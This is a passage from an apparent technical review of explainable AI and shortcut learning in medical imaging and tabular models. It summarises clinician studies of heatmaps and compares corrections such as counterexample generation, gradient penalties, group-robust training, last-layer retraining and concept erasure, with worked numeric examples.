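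These heatmaps showed plainly that the model was using areas outside the lungs, so the heatmaps themselves were not the problem. Clinicians may have missed this because they weren't looking for it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased in this way. They also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who used the tool every day would see many more, but might also stop looking at the heatmaps.

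### Does an odd heatmap mean a wrong prediction?

Doctors tend to accept a prediction if its heatmap looks sensible and reject it if the heatmap looks odd. This works only if the heatmap is faithful to the model and if heatmaps look worse when the model is wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 16 heatmap methods against both requirements in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. They drew up the requirements after a study with 30 neurosurgeons. They tested the methods on one set of models for grading brain tumours on MRI scans and another for detecting torn cartilage in the knee.

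An MRI examination produces several kinds of scan of the same tissue, and doctors don't treat them equally. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the time on the scan taken with a contrast agent. Jin and colleagues therefore score a heatmap by

score = Σ *φ*ₘ*p*ₘ / Σ *φ*ₘ, summed over the kinds of scan *m*

where *p*ₘ is the share of the heatmap on scan *m* that falls inside the tumour and *φ*ₘ is how important that scan is to the model.

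Researchers tested faithfulness using artificial tumours whose shape always matched the correct grade on the contrast scan, but only 70% of the time on a second scan. The model learned to use the contrast scan alone. Guided backpropagation had the highest average score, 0.49 out of 1, while integrated gradients scored 0.22 and LIME 0.05.

Even 0.49 may be too high, because the other scans have an importance of zero and the score ignores whatever the heatmap marks on them. A heatmap that marked exactly the tumour on every scan would score 1, even though the model used only one of them. Guided backpropagation's score is the most likely to be inflated, given the method's false alarms in the chest X-ray experiments.

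On real brain scans, removing the regions that the best methods highlighted lowered accuracy much faster than removing random regions. On knee scans, no method did better than random removal. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other, so a hospital can't choose a heatmap method for one kind of scan based on its results on another.

The methods did no better on the second requirement. For brain tumours, occlusion separated correct from incorrect predictions most clearly, with a median score of 0.55 when the model was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. But the two ranges overlapped so much that a doctor could not reliably spot an error from one heatmap, and each heatmap took almost half an hour to compute. For knees, no method gave higher scores to correct predictions. That test was loose because the reference boxes enclosed the whole cartilage, so a heatmap could score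 well without marking the tear.

Doctors also disagree about what looks sensible. In a related paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh asked six neurosurgeons to rate heatmaps. Agreement among the neurosurgeons was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### What pathologists like

Pathologists have rated heatmaps too, though on easier cases. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) showed five kinds of heatmap to all 15 pathologists in one German hospital department. The model graded prostate cancer on the Gleason scale, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of 10 slides and preferred Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that marks broad regions. They found methods that scatter colour over single pixels harder to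 understand. In 29 of the 44 evaluations they agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy.

These ratings measure plausibility. Manz and colleagues picked slides that the model graded mostly correctly, so the study cannot show whether a heatmap helps a pathologist catch a mistake. A software error inverted one of the two Grad-CAM displays, so that it highlighted the regions that mattered least, yet Grad-CAM still came second overall. Most pathologists preferred the other display, which was correct, and this may explain the ranking. Even so, the result shows that a method can do well in this kind of survey when half of its output is wrong.

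Other studies also have the problem of showing participants only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would raise their accuracy.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

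| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The last row of the table matters most for detecting shortcuts, but it has only six studies, by far the fewest. In one, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where it had deliberately been made to give a wrong answer. In another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. The two positive results came from designs meant to slow the reader down, such as presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses. More trust is a benefit only if the model is trustworthy, so the second row is of little use without the last.

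Some of the positive results on decisions also need careful interpretation. Ud Din and colleagues include among them a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a model's predictions and heatmaps, but the predictions alone could account for much of that rise.

The evidence is also limited. The median study had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In the study they consider most rigorous, the 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps, but they were not medical experts.

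### Readers of highlighted words and of plots

People can notice that a model relies on a shortcut when the shortcut is easy to name and they have something to compare the model with. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they asked 100 people recruited online to choose between two classifiers that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One classifier had learned from words that would not help on other texts, such as parts of email headers. It did better than the other on held-out messages but worse on a separate collection of religious websites. Participants read a few messages with the important words marked. With the best selection of messages, 89% picked the classifier that worked better on the websites.

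In a study from the same paper, 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course saw predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing the explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The clinicians in the *JAMA* study had a harder task because they saw one model at a time, had a patient to diagnose, and had to infer from highlighted bone that the model was using age. A moderator who reads highlighted comments all day is in a similar position, but can understand a highlighted word such as "Muslim" directly.

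The people who read explanations of models for tabular data are often the people who built the models. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, studied data scientists who used SHAP charts and the curves of additive models, the kind of model that exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. The researchers watched 11 data scientists explore a model with these tools and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from opponents of such models.

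Later work has not overturned this finding. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note that the tools have had limited success in practice despite much work on their design. They look for reasons in how people gain expertise at work.

### Five questions for pathology

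Expert guidance is weaker evidence than these studies, because it records what informed people recommend and not what happened when someone followed the advice. It is still useful for matching methods to questions. The most detailed guidance for pathology comes from the computational-pathology group of MICCAI, a society for medical image computing. In August 2026, Innani and colleagues set out the group's five questions:

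| Question | Recommended methods | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM or attention maps; LIME or RISE for closed models | Shows association only |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Relevance propagation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT; SHAP for meaningful features | Depends on the baseline or propagation rule |
| Does this region influence the decision? | Occlusion or RISE | Blank patches are unrealistic |
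| Why, in a pathologist's terms? | Concept activation, image-and-text models, similar cases, counterfactuals | Concepts may be badly defined |
| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals, similar cases, trust scores | Similarity thresholds differ between hospitals |

RISE hides many random parts of an image and averages the effects. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. A trust score measures how close a new case is to labelled training cases.

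The last question covers three situations that call for different methods. The prediction may be unstable, and a counterfactual shows the small change that would reverse it. The case may be ambiguous, and looking at similar training cases reveals their conflicting labels. Or the case may resemble nothing in the training data, which a low trust score would show.

Innani and colleagues reserve SHAP for models whose inputs already have a biological meaning, such as cell densities or gland counts. Most slide models instead receive a list of numbers for each tile, and a pathologist can't interpret a high SHAP score for one of those numbers.

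They also advise researchers to report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and to describe where the two disagree. This is good advice, mainly because the perturbation test checks whether the model responds to the highlighted region. Agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, as the GPT-2 experiment showed, and two methods that score single regions can both miss a stain that covers the whole slide. The group's suggestion to vary the colours would reveal the stain's effect if researchers changed the entire slide rather than one patch.

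The recommendation to use attention maps for the first question is harder to accept without that second step, because under the pooling formula the brightest tile can be one that lowered the score. Innani and colleagues warn that such maps show only correlation, and they want researchers to test them across scanners and hospitals. But nobody has yet shown that teams who follow the five questions find more faults than teams who don't.

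### Advice from the makers of SHAP

For tables, the SHAP developers' main warning is against treating the patterns a model uses to predict as causes in the world. The software's documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, and several economists and computer scientists. They simulate a company that wants to know which customers will renew a subscription. SHAP correctly shows that the model predicts more renewals among customers who report more bugs. This happens because customers who need the product most report more of the bugs they encounter and also renew more often. A manager who used the SHAP chart to guide decisions would wrongly conclude that bugs increase renewals.

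The article recommends SHAP for understanding and debugging a model. To decide what to change, the analyst should name the effect of interest, list what could confound it, and use a method built to estimate causal effects. One such method, double machine learning, removes the parts of the input and the outcome that the measured confounders predict, then estimates how what remains of the two is related. If an important confounder is unmeasured, the company needs an experiment or another source of variation in the input that the confounder does not affect.

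The two sets of advice are in tension because the pathology group recommends using SHAP on features that people understand, and those are the features people most readily mistake for causes. People can easily read "gland count" or "median home value" as a cause, but not the 417th number representing a tile.

### Should explanations be required?

In November 2025, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published a framework for AI-based biomarkers, which are measurements that software derives from patient data to guide cancer diagnosis or treatment. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* describes the framework as a response to the lack of guidance on validating such tools and using them safely. Over four rounds, a panel of 37 experts agreed to class sound reference labels, good performance and evidence that the tool works on other patients as essential,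 and explainability as recommended.

In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it a "false hope" that current methods could explain a decision about an individual patient, and warned against requiring explanations before a model can be used clinically. They argued that thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that built the model, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

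The *JAMA* study partly supports them, because showing clinicians heatmaps did not adequately protect against a biased model. But validation cannot reveal a shortcut that works at every test site. It can also miss a poorly chosen label, since the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed any test of how well it predicted cost. ESMO's requirement for sound reference labels addresses this second problem better than a SHAP chart would.

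Innani and colleagues don't consider explanations necessary in every case, but they want stronger evidence as the risk rises. A heatmap might be enough for a tool that sorts slides before a pathologist sees them, while a high-risk tool would need several explanation methods and tests across hospitals. This seems the most workable of the proposals, as long as regulators treat the explanations as material for investigators and don't rely on busy doctors to spot a model's faults.

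Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, rather than black boxes with or without explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same as the model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jin and colleagues cite her argument after the 16 heatmap methods they tested failed, but add that readable models also need to be tested for faithfulness.

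Her argument is strongest for tables, as the additive model for pneumonia illustrates. It is weaker for slides, where the closest equivalent is a model that first predicts named concepts, such as gland shape, and then bases its diagnosis on them. Innani and colleagues say that pathology still has few strong examples. The data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* misread both additive-model plots and SHAP charts, so people need to learn how to interpret even a fully readable model.

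## Before-and-after tests of corrections

Once builders know that a model relies on a shortcut, they can change the training data, change the loss function, or adjust the trained model. Ordinary held-out accuracy is a poor test of these corrections because it can fall when the correction works. For example, a model that stops using a hospital's stain loses an advantage it had on slides from the same hospitals. Researchers therefore compare accuracy before and after the correction, either within subgroups or on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

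### Balancing the data and generating counterexamples

Suppose 1,000 lymph-node tiles come from two hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 480 | 20 |
| Healthy | 20 | 480 |

A rule that calls every tile from hospital A a tumour is right 96% of the time. If the builders keep only 20 tiles from each of the four groups (tumour or not, hospital A or B), the rule's accuracy drops to 50%, but they lose 920 tiles. They could instead keep every tile and give each rare one a weight *w* of 12.5 and each common one a weight of 0.52, so that the four groups count equally. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the weighted data are then about as informative as 154 equally weighted tiles. Either way, the model sees only 20 tumour tiles from hospital B.

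Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, fill such gaps with new images:

1. An image generator edits a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A judge, who can be a person, decides whether the edit also changed the true class.
3. If it did not, the classifier was responding to something irrelevant, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
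4. The builders retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

The judge has to recognise the true class but doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. One test used 1,507 images of follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, from rat ovaries. A follicle's class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone gives the right class for 82% of the images. The original network scored 65.9% and the corrected one 83.9%, averaged over the four combinations of class and size. Classifying by size alone would score 50% on this measure. Before the correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the cells.

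How well the correction works depends heavily on the generator and the judge. On lymph-node tiles, the researchers' preferred generator raised the average accuracy of the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%, while two others lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. In a test on simple squares, a judge who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. This kind of damage could be detected by measuring accuracy on real images from each group, but ordinary validation accuracy might miss it because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut.

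### Penalising attention to forbidden inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data alone and add a penalty to the training objective. An expert marks inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

−Σ *y*ᵢₖ log *p*ᵢₖ + λ₁ Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ᵢⱼ Σ log *p*ᵢₖ)² + λ₂ Σ *θ*²

Here *y*ᵢₖ is 1 if example *i* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢₖ is the predicted probability of that class. The first term is small when the predictions are correct. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if input *j* of example *i* is forbidden, so the middle term grows with the slope of the output with respect to forbidden inputs. The last term keeps the network's parameters *θ* small.

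In one test, each picture of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Without the penalty for relying on the squares, the network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures and 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same design reached on ordinary digits.

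The penalty also worked on a table that combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours, either of which could predict the label. Removing the iris columns at test time lowered the original network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with a penalty on using those columns, the network was almost as accurate without them as with them.

λ₁ is hard to set because validation data with the same shortcut cannot show which value is best. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms of the loss similar in size. With a much larger value, the network did no better than guessing.

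The penalty applies to an explanation, so it can hide a shortcut without removing it. Suppose a pen mark is either absent (*x* = 0) or present (*x* = 1), and a network's output is 0 up to *x* = 0.4, rises to 1 by *x* = 0.6 and then stays flat. The slope is zero at both values that occur in the data, so the penalty is zero and a gradient heatmap leaves the pen mark blank. Yet erasing the mark changes the output from 1 to 0. The digit networks cannot have relied much on a shortcut hidden this way, because the random squares would then have kept test accuracy low. To rule out a hidden shortcut in other cases, a tester has to change the input and rerun the model, because the explanation used in training would look clean whether or not the shortcut remained.

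### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group with 20 tiles has little influence. Group-weighted training instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over *θ*: the largest, over all groups *g*, of (average error in group *g*)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports that this method fails in large networks if applied naively. Such a network can fit every training example, including the 20 rare ones, so its training error is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. The poor results appear only on new examples. Combining the method with a stronger penalty on large parameters or with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed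 high.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a much cheaper correction. It assumes that an ordinary network has learned the right features as well as the shortcut, and that the fault lies in how the last layer weights them. The procedure is:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
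2. Take a small set of examples with known labels and known shortcut status, and divide it into groups by both.
3. Discard examples until the groups are the same size.
4. Run the remaining examples through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting numbers.

Suppose the old last layer computed *t* + 3*s*, where *t* measures the shape of the nuclei and *s* measures the stain. In the balanced set, *s* does not help predict the diagnosis, so the new layer gives it a weight near zero. But if the frozen layers output only the sum *t* + *s*, the new layer cannot remove *s* without also removing *t*.

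Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer re-training on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They conclude that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but that the model remains susceptible to shortcuts.

### Erasing a direction

Instead of leaving the last layer to ignore the hospital, a developer can try to remove the hospital from the list of numbers *h* that the last layer receives. Let *z* be 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. If the hospital of each tile is known, the formula in *LEACE* (2023) reduces to

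*h*′ = *h* − [Cov(*h*, *z*) / Var(*z*)] × (*z* − average of *z*)

The fraction equals the difference between the two hospitals' average values of *h*, so the formula shifts the values for each hospital's tiles so that the averages match. Every number in *h*′ then has zero covariance with the hospital. Under the usual training losses, no linear classifier that predicts the hospital from *h*′ can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

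New slides may arrive without a hospital label. For these, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a version that amounts to

*h*′ = *h* − *SPS*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of *h* and *S* is the square root of its covariance matrix. *S*⁻¹ rescales the numbers so that all directions vary equally and without correlation, *P* picks out the directions that vary with the hospital, and *S* converts the result back to the original units.

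Linear erasure removes only linear information. Suppose one number in the representation *h* is 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four tiles from hospital A, and always 1 on tiles from hospital B. Both averages are 1, so erasure changes nothing. But the rule "hospital B if the number is 1" is always right. Even ranking tiles by this number puts a tile from B above one from A 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. Auditors should therefore check an erased representation by training a nonlinear classifier on it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that such classifiers can recover attributes after linear erasure.

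In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove nonlinear as well as linear information and track how much usefulness the representation loses. Representations from more capable models lost less.

Erasure can also damage a signal that was clean. Suppose a number is 1 for tumour tiles and 0 for healthy ones at both hospitals, and each hospital supplies the same number of tiles. Tumours make up 80% of A's tiles and 20% of B's, so the hospital averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and erasure subtracts 0.3 at A and adds 0.3 at B:

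| Tile | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | 0.3 |

The gap between tumour and healthy tiles shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and you can now tell exactly which hospital a tumour tile came from by its number. A test that predicts the hospital separately within each diagnosis would detect this problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts global erasure with a version that applies the erasure condition within each class. The within-class version would have left these numbers unchanged.

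### Comparing corrections on the same tasks

Bender and colleagues compared their generated counterexamples with most of these corrections, using the average accuracy of the four groups. They used the real collection for the follicle task. For the other two tasks, they drew 1,000 training images in which the shortcut and the label were strongly correlated.

| Correction | Lymph-node tiles (hospital) | Follicles (size) | Smiling faces (copyright tag) |
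|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 65.9% | 51.3% |
| Group-weighted training | 72.6% | 79.2% | 56.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.9% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| Removing the shortcut's direction | 72.1% | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| Penalising slopes along that direction | 81.3% | 79.8% | 68.7% |
| Generated counterexamples | 78.7% | 83.9% | 79.6% |

Every correction helped on these tasks, though last-layer retraining barely helped with the copyright tag. Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods received perfect group labels and theirs did not. But their judge in most experiments was a network trained on a larger dataset without the shortcut, and anyone with such a dataset could train the classifier on it directly. They tested a human judge only on the simple squares, with a weaker shortcut. The human judge improved the classifier, so the method is promising, but the table doesn't show how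 well it would work with a pathologist as the judge.

Gains were also smaller when the uncorrected model was more accurate. With the pathology encoder UNI and a linear last layer, group accuracy on the lymph-node tiles was 70.6% before correction, 73.6% after last-layer retraining and 75.2% with generated counterexamples.

### Removing the hospital from pathology models

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, adds a small trainable network, called an adapter, to a frozen encoder. One classifier predicts the disease from the adapter's output and another predicts the hospital. The hospital classifier trains normally, but its slopes change sign before they reach the adapter, so the adapter in effect minimises

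disease error − λ × hospital error

The data were 4,029 tiles of two breast cancer types from four hospitals. These results are typical:

| Encoder | Hospital AUC before | Hospital AUC after | Disease accuracy before | Disease accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.96 | 0.51 | 92% | 92% |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 91% | 91% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 91% | 92% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 87% | 86% |

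An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the hospital information is gone, or only that this hospital classifier failed to detect it. With another encoder, MUSK, the hospital AUC was 0.50 in every fold, which suggests that the classifier had stopped responding to its input. Training a new hospital classifier on the finished adapter's output would settle the question, but Zhang (2026) does not report doing so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*. The disease test also used the same four hospitals, so it cannot show better performance elsewhere, although Zhang reports that the approach is particularly effective on data from outside the training domain.

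Other researchers change the encoder itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their mean robustness index on PathoROB from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.92. Before fine-tuning, clustering Phikon-v2's lymph-node tiles grouped them by hospital, with no relation to the diagnosis. Afterwards, the clusters matched the diagnosis and bore no relation to the hospital, although the fine-tuning had used no slides from the five hospitals that supplied the tiles.

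Average performance on three collections of other tasks also rose. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, which is true of the averages, but one encoder, H0-mini, lost about a point on each of three kinds of tile classification. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also points out that, as of September 2026, the preprint had no method section, so nobody could reproduce the procedure.

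That paper describes its own method, SPECTRA, in full. It uses low-rank adapters, which leave each of the encoder's weight tables *W* frozen and add the product of two much narrower tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Only *B* and *A* change in training, and they amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters. The training slides show the same 46 tissue types under ten stains and five scanners, with matching tiles at 16,278 locations. At each step, the encoder is given a tile and has to pick, from 900 candidates, the one that shows the same location under another stain or scanner. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help.

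SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. The researchers used the index to decide when to stop training, so those gains somewhat overstate the improvement. Results on the independent tests also mostly improved, and slide classification improved for every encoder. But on one set of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

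Accuracy might have fallen because the encoders stopped using hospital signatures, which are strong in that collection, or because they lost biological information. Repeating the comparison with whole hospitals held out would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a related kind of adapter on tiles with strongly altered colours. The tuned encoders showed fewer signs of which dataset a tile came from. Better predictions on new patients would be stronger evidence.

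### Robustness losses on 27,042 slides

The strongest evidence for a correction in pathology comes from a study that leaves the encoder unchanged. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, used 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients with colorectal cancer. They scanned the same tissue on several scanners and trained the small slide-level model to minimise

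classification error + *w* × (tile mismatch + squared difference between the slide scores)

The tile mismatch is small when the model represents the same spot similarly on two scanners and differently from other patients' tissue. The last term penalises differences between final scores for the same tissue.

The researchers then tested survival predictions on 2,875 other patients. Each had one slide stained and scanned in the UK, and another from the same tumour stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. Without the extra terms, two versions of a patient's slide received the same risk classification, high or low, about 75% of the time with the encoder Hibou-L, 82% with Phikon-v2, and 85 to 91% with six others. With the extra terms, agreement rose for all eight encoders and exceeded 93% for those six. Survival rankings also became more accurate for every encoder except Virchow2, where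 the change was not significant.

In a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Virchow2's agreement rose from 80% to 97% and its AUC from 0.63 to 0.73. Builders have to report accuracy and agreement together, because a model that gave every patient the same score would have perfect agreement. Raising *w* kept improving agreement but eventually lowered accuracy. The best value of *w* ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so builders have to tune it on separate data.

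A simple classifier could still identify the scanner from the frozen encoders' output at least 98.6% of the time. The correction therefore changes what the slide model uses, while the scanner information remains available to it. The test is more convincing than a fall in hospital AUC because it measures the predictions a patient would receive. However, pairs of scans show only what differs between them. An ink mark on the glass appears in every scan of that slide, so these terms would not penalize a model for using it.

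### Deleting a column leaves its proxies

For tabular data, the obvious correction is to delete the unwanted column. Suppose two groups of patients, X and Y, are the same size and equally ill. Group X receives less care, so its members cost $4,000 a year each, compared with $5,000 for members of group Y. Suppose also that 80% of group X and 20% of group Y live in the east of the city.

A model with only the district column predicts $4,200 for the east, where 80% of residents belong to X, and $4,800 for the west. If another column, such as preferred clinic, is equally informative and independent of district within each group, the model can combine the two. To the nearest $5, the average predictions are:

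| Columns | Group X | Group Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | $4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| District only | $4,320 | $4,680 | $360 |
| District and clinic | $4,235 | $4,765 | $530 |

Each further proxy would bring the gap closer to the original $1,000. The explanation also becomes less informative. In the district-only model, SHAP gives living in the east a score of −$300 and gives group membership no score, because the group column is no longer an input. To find the gap, an auditor has to keep that column outside the model and compare predictions for equally ill members of both groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the cost algorithm.

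In this example, keeping the group column during training works better than deleting it. District and clinic add no information beyond group, so an additive model trained with the group column gives them no weight. If the analyst then sets that column to its average for everyone, all predictions become $4,500. Any real effect of district would remain after this step, whereas deleting the column would mix that effect with the effect of group.

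### Reweighting people and constraining effects

Reweighting can correct for who ended up in the data. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, higher age appeared to lower risk because the model saw only hospital patients. A small invented population shows how weights can undo this:

| | Young, ill | Young, healthy | Old, ill | Old, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
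| Share admitted to hospital | 50% | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| In hospital | 10 | 10 | 50 | 200 |

In hospital, 50% of the young and 20% of the old have kidney disease, but the true figures are 2% and 9%. If we weight each patient by 1/(share of their group admitted), the ten healthy young patients represent 1,000 people, and the other groups also return to their true sizes.

The analyst needs to know the admission rates, which cannot be calculated from the hospital's own data. Weighting also cannot correct for the absence of people or places that had no chance of appearing, such as the counties missing from the fentanyl study because they had too few deaths.

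A constraint on direction forces the prediction never to fall as a chosen column rises. For the pneumonia model, builders could require that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. But if another column carries the same pattern, the constraint may only move it. Suppose that in the training data

risk = −2 × asthma

and that a column for wheezing has a correlation of 0.8 with asthma, with both columns standardised. Without a constraint, a linear model gives asthma a weight of −2 and wheezing a weight of 0. If asthma's weight cannot be negative, the best fit gives it 0 and gives wheezing −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The asthma score now looks harmless, but most asthmatics still receive a lower predicted risk because they wheeze. Comparing the average predictions for patients with and without asthma would reveal this, while a plot of the asthma term would not.

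A constraint can also make predictions worse for the people the model is meant for. Forcing predicted risk to rise with age would agree with medical knowledge but lower accuracy for the simulated inpatients, whose risk falls with age. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the model is for inpatients or the general population.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

Most of these corrections require someone to identify a suspected shortcut first. Group-weighted training and last-layer retraining require knowing which examples contain the shortcut, attribution penalties require knowing which inputs to forbid, and erasure requires a label for the attribute. Handling several shortcuts is harder because each one that can be present or absent doubles the number of groups. Two classes and ten such shortcuts give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, more than the number of images in most of the comparisons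 by Bender and colleagues.

Identifying a pattern in the data is not enough for a correction to help if the model doesn't use that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava saw no improvement when they corrected for the film-review words that their edits had not confirmed as shortcuts.

A correction can also target too broad a source of bias, such as the hospital when the signal comes from the individual slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tested seven pathology encoders on prostate tissue and found that a classifier could identify a tile's slide 81 to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower across slides than within them. Balancing the hospitals would not remove this slide-specific signal, because slides from the same hospital also differ. Testing on slides that contributed no training tiles would expose it.

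Ross and colleagues offer a method for cases where nobody has identified the misleading input in advance. They train a network, train another that is forbidden to use the inputs the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the networks that reach similar accuracy using different inputs. On the digits with grey squares, one round restored normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started using the squares again. The expert's choice is easy when a network relies on a grey square, but much harder when the alternatives are two plausible columns in a county table.

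Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, test whether a medical-image classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Their image generator removes or adds the feature while changing as little else as possible, and they measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. To validate the test, they train classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contain the shortcut. Predictions should change most for the classifier trained on the most biased data. Running the same edits before and after a correction would show how much reliance on the pacemaker remains. A model that passes may still respond to another feature, such as a chest drain, which needs a separate test with its own edits.
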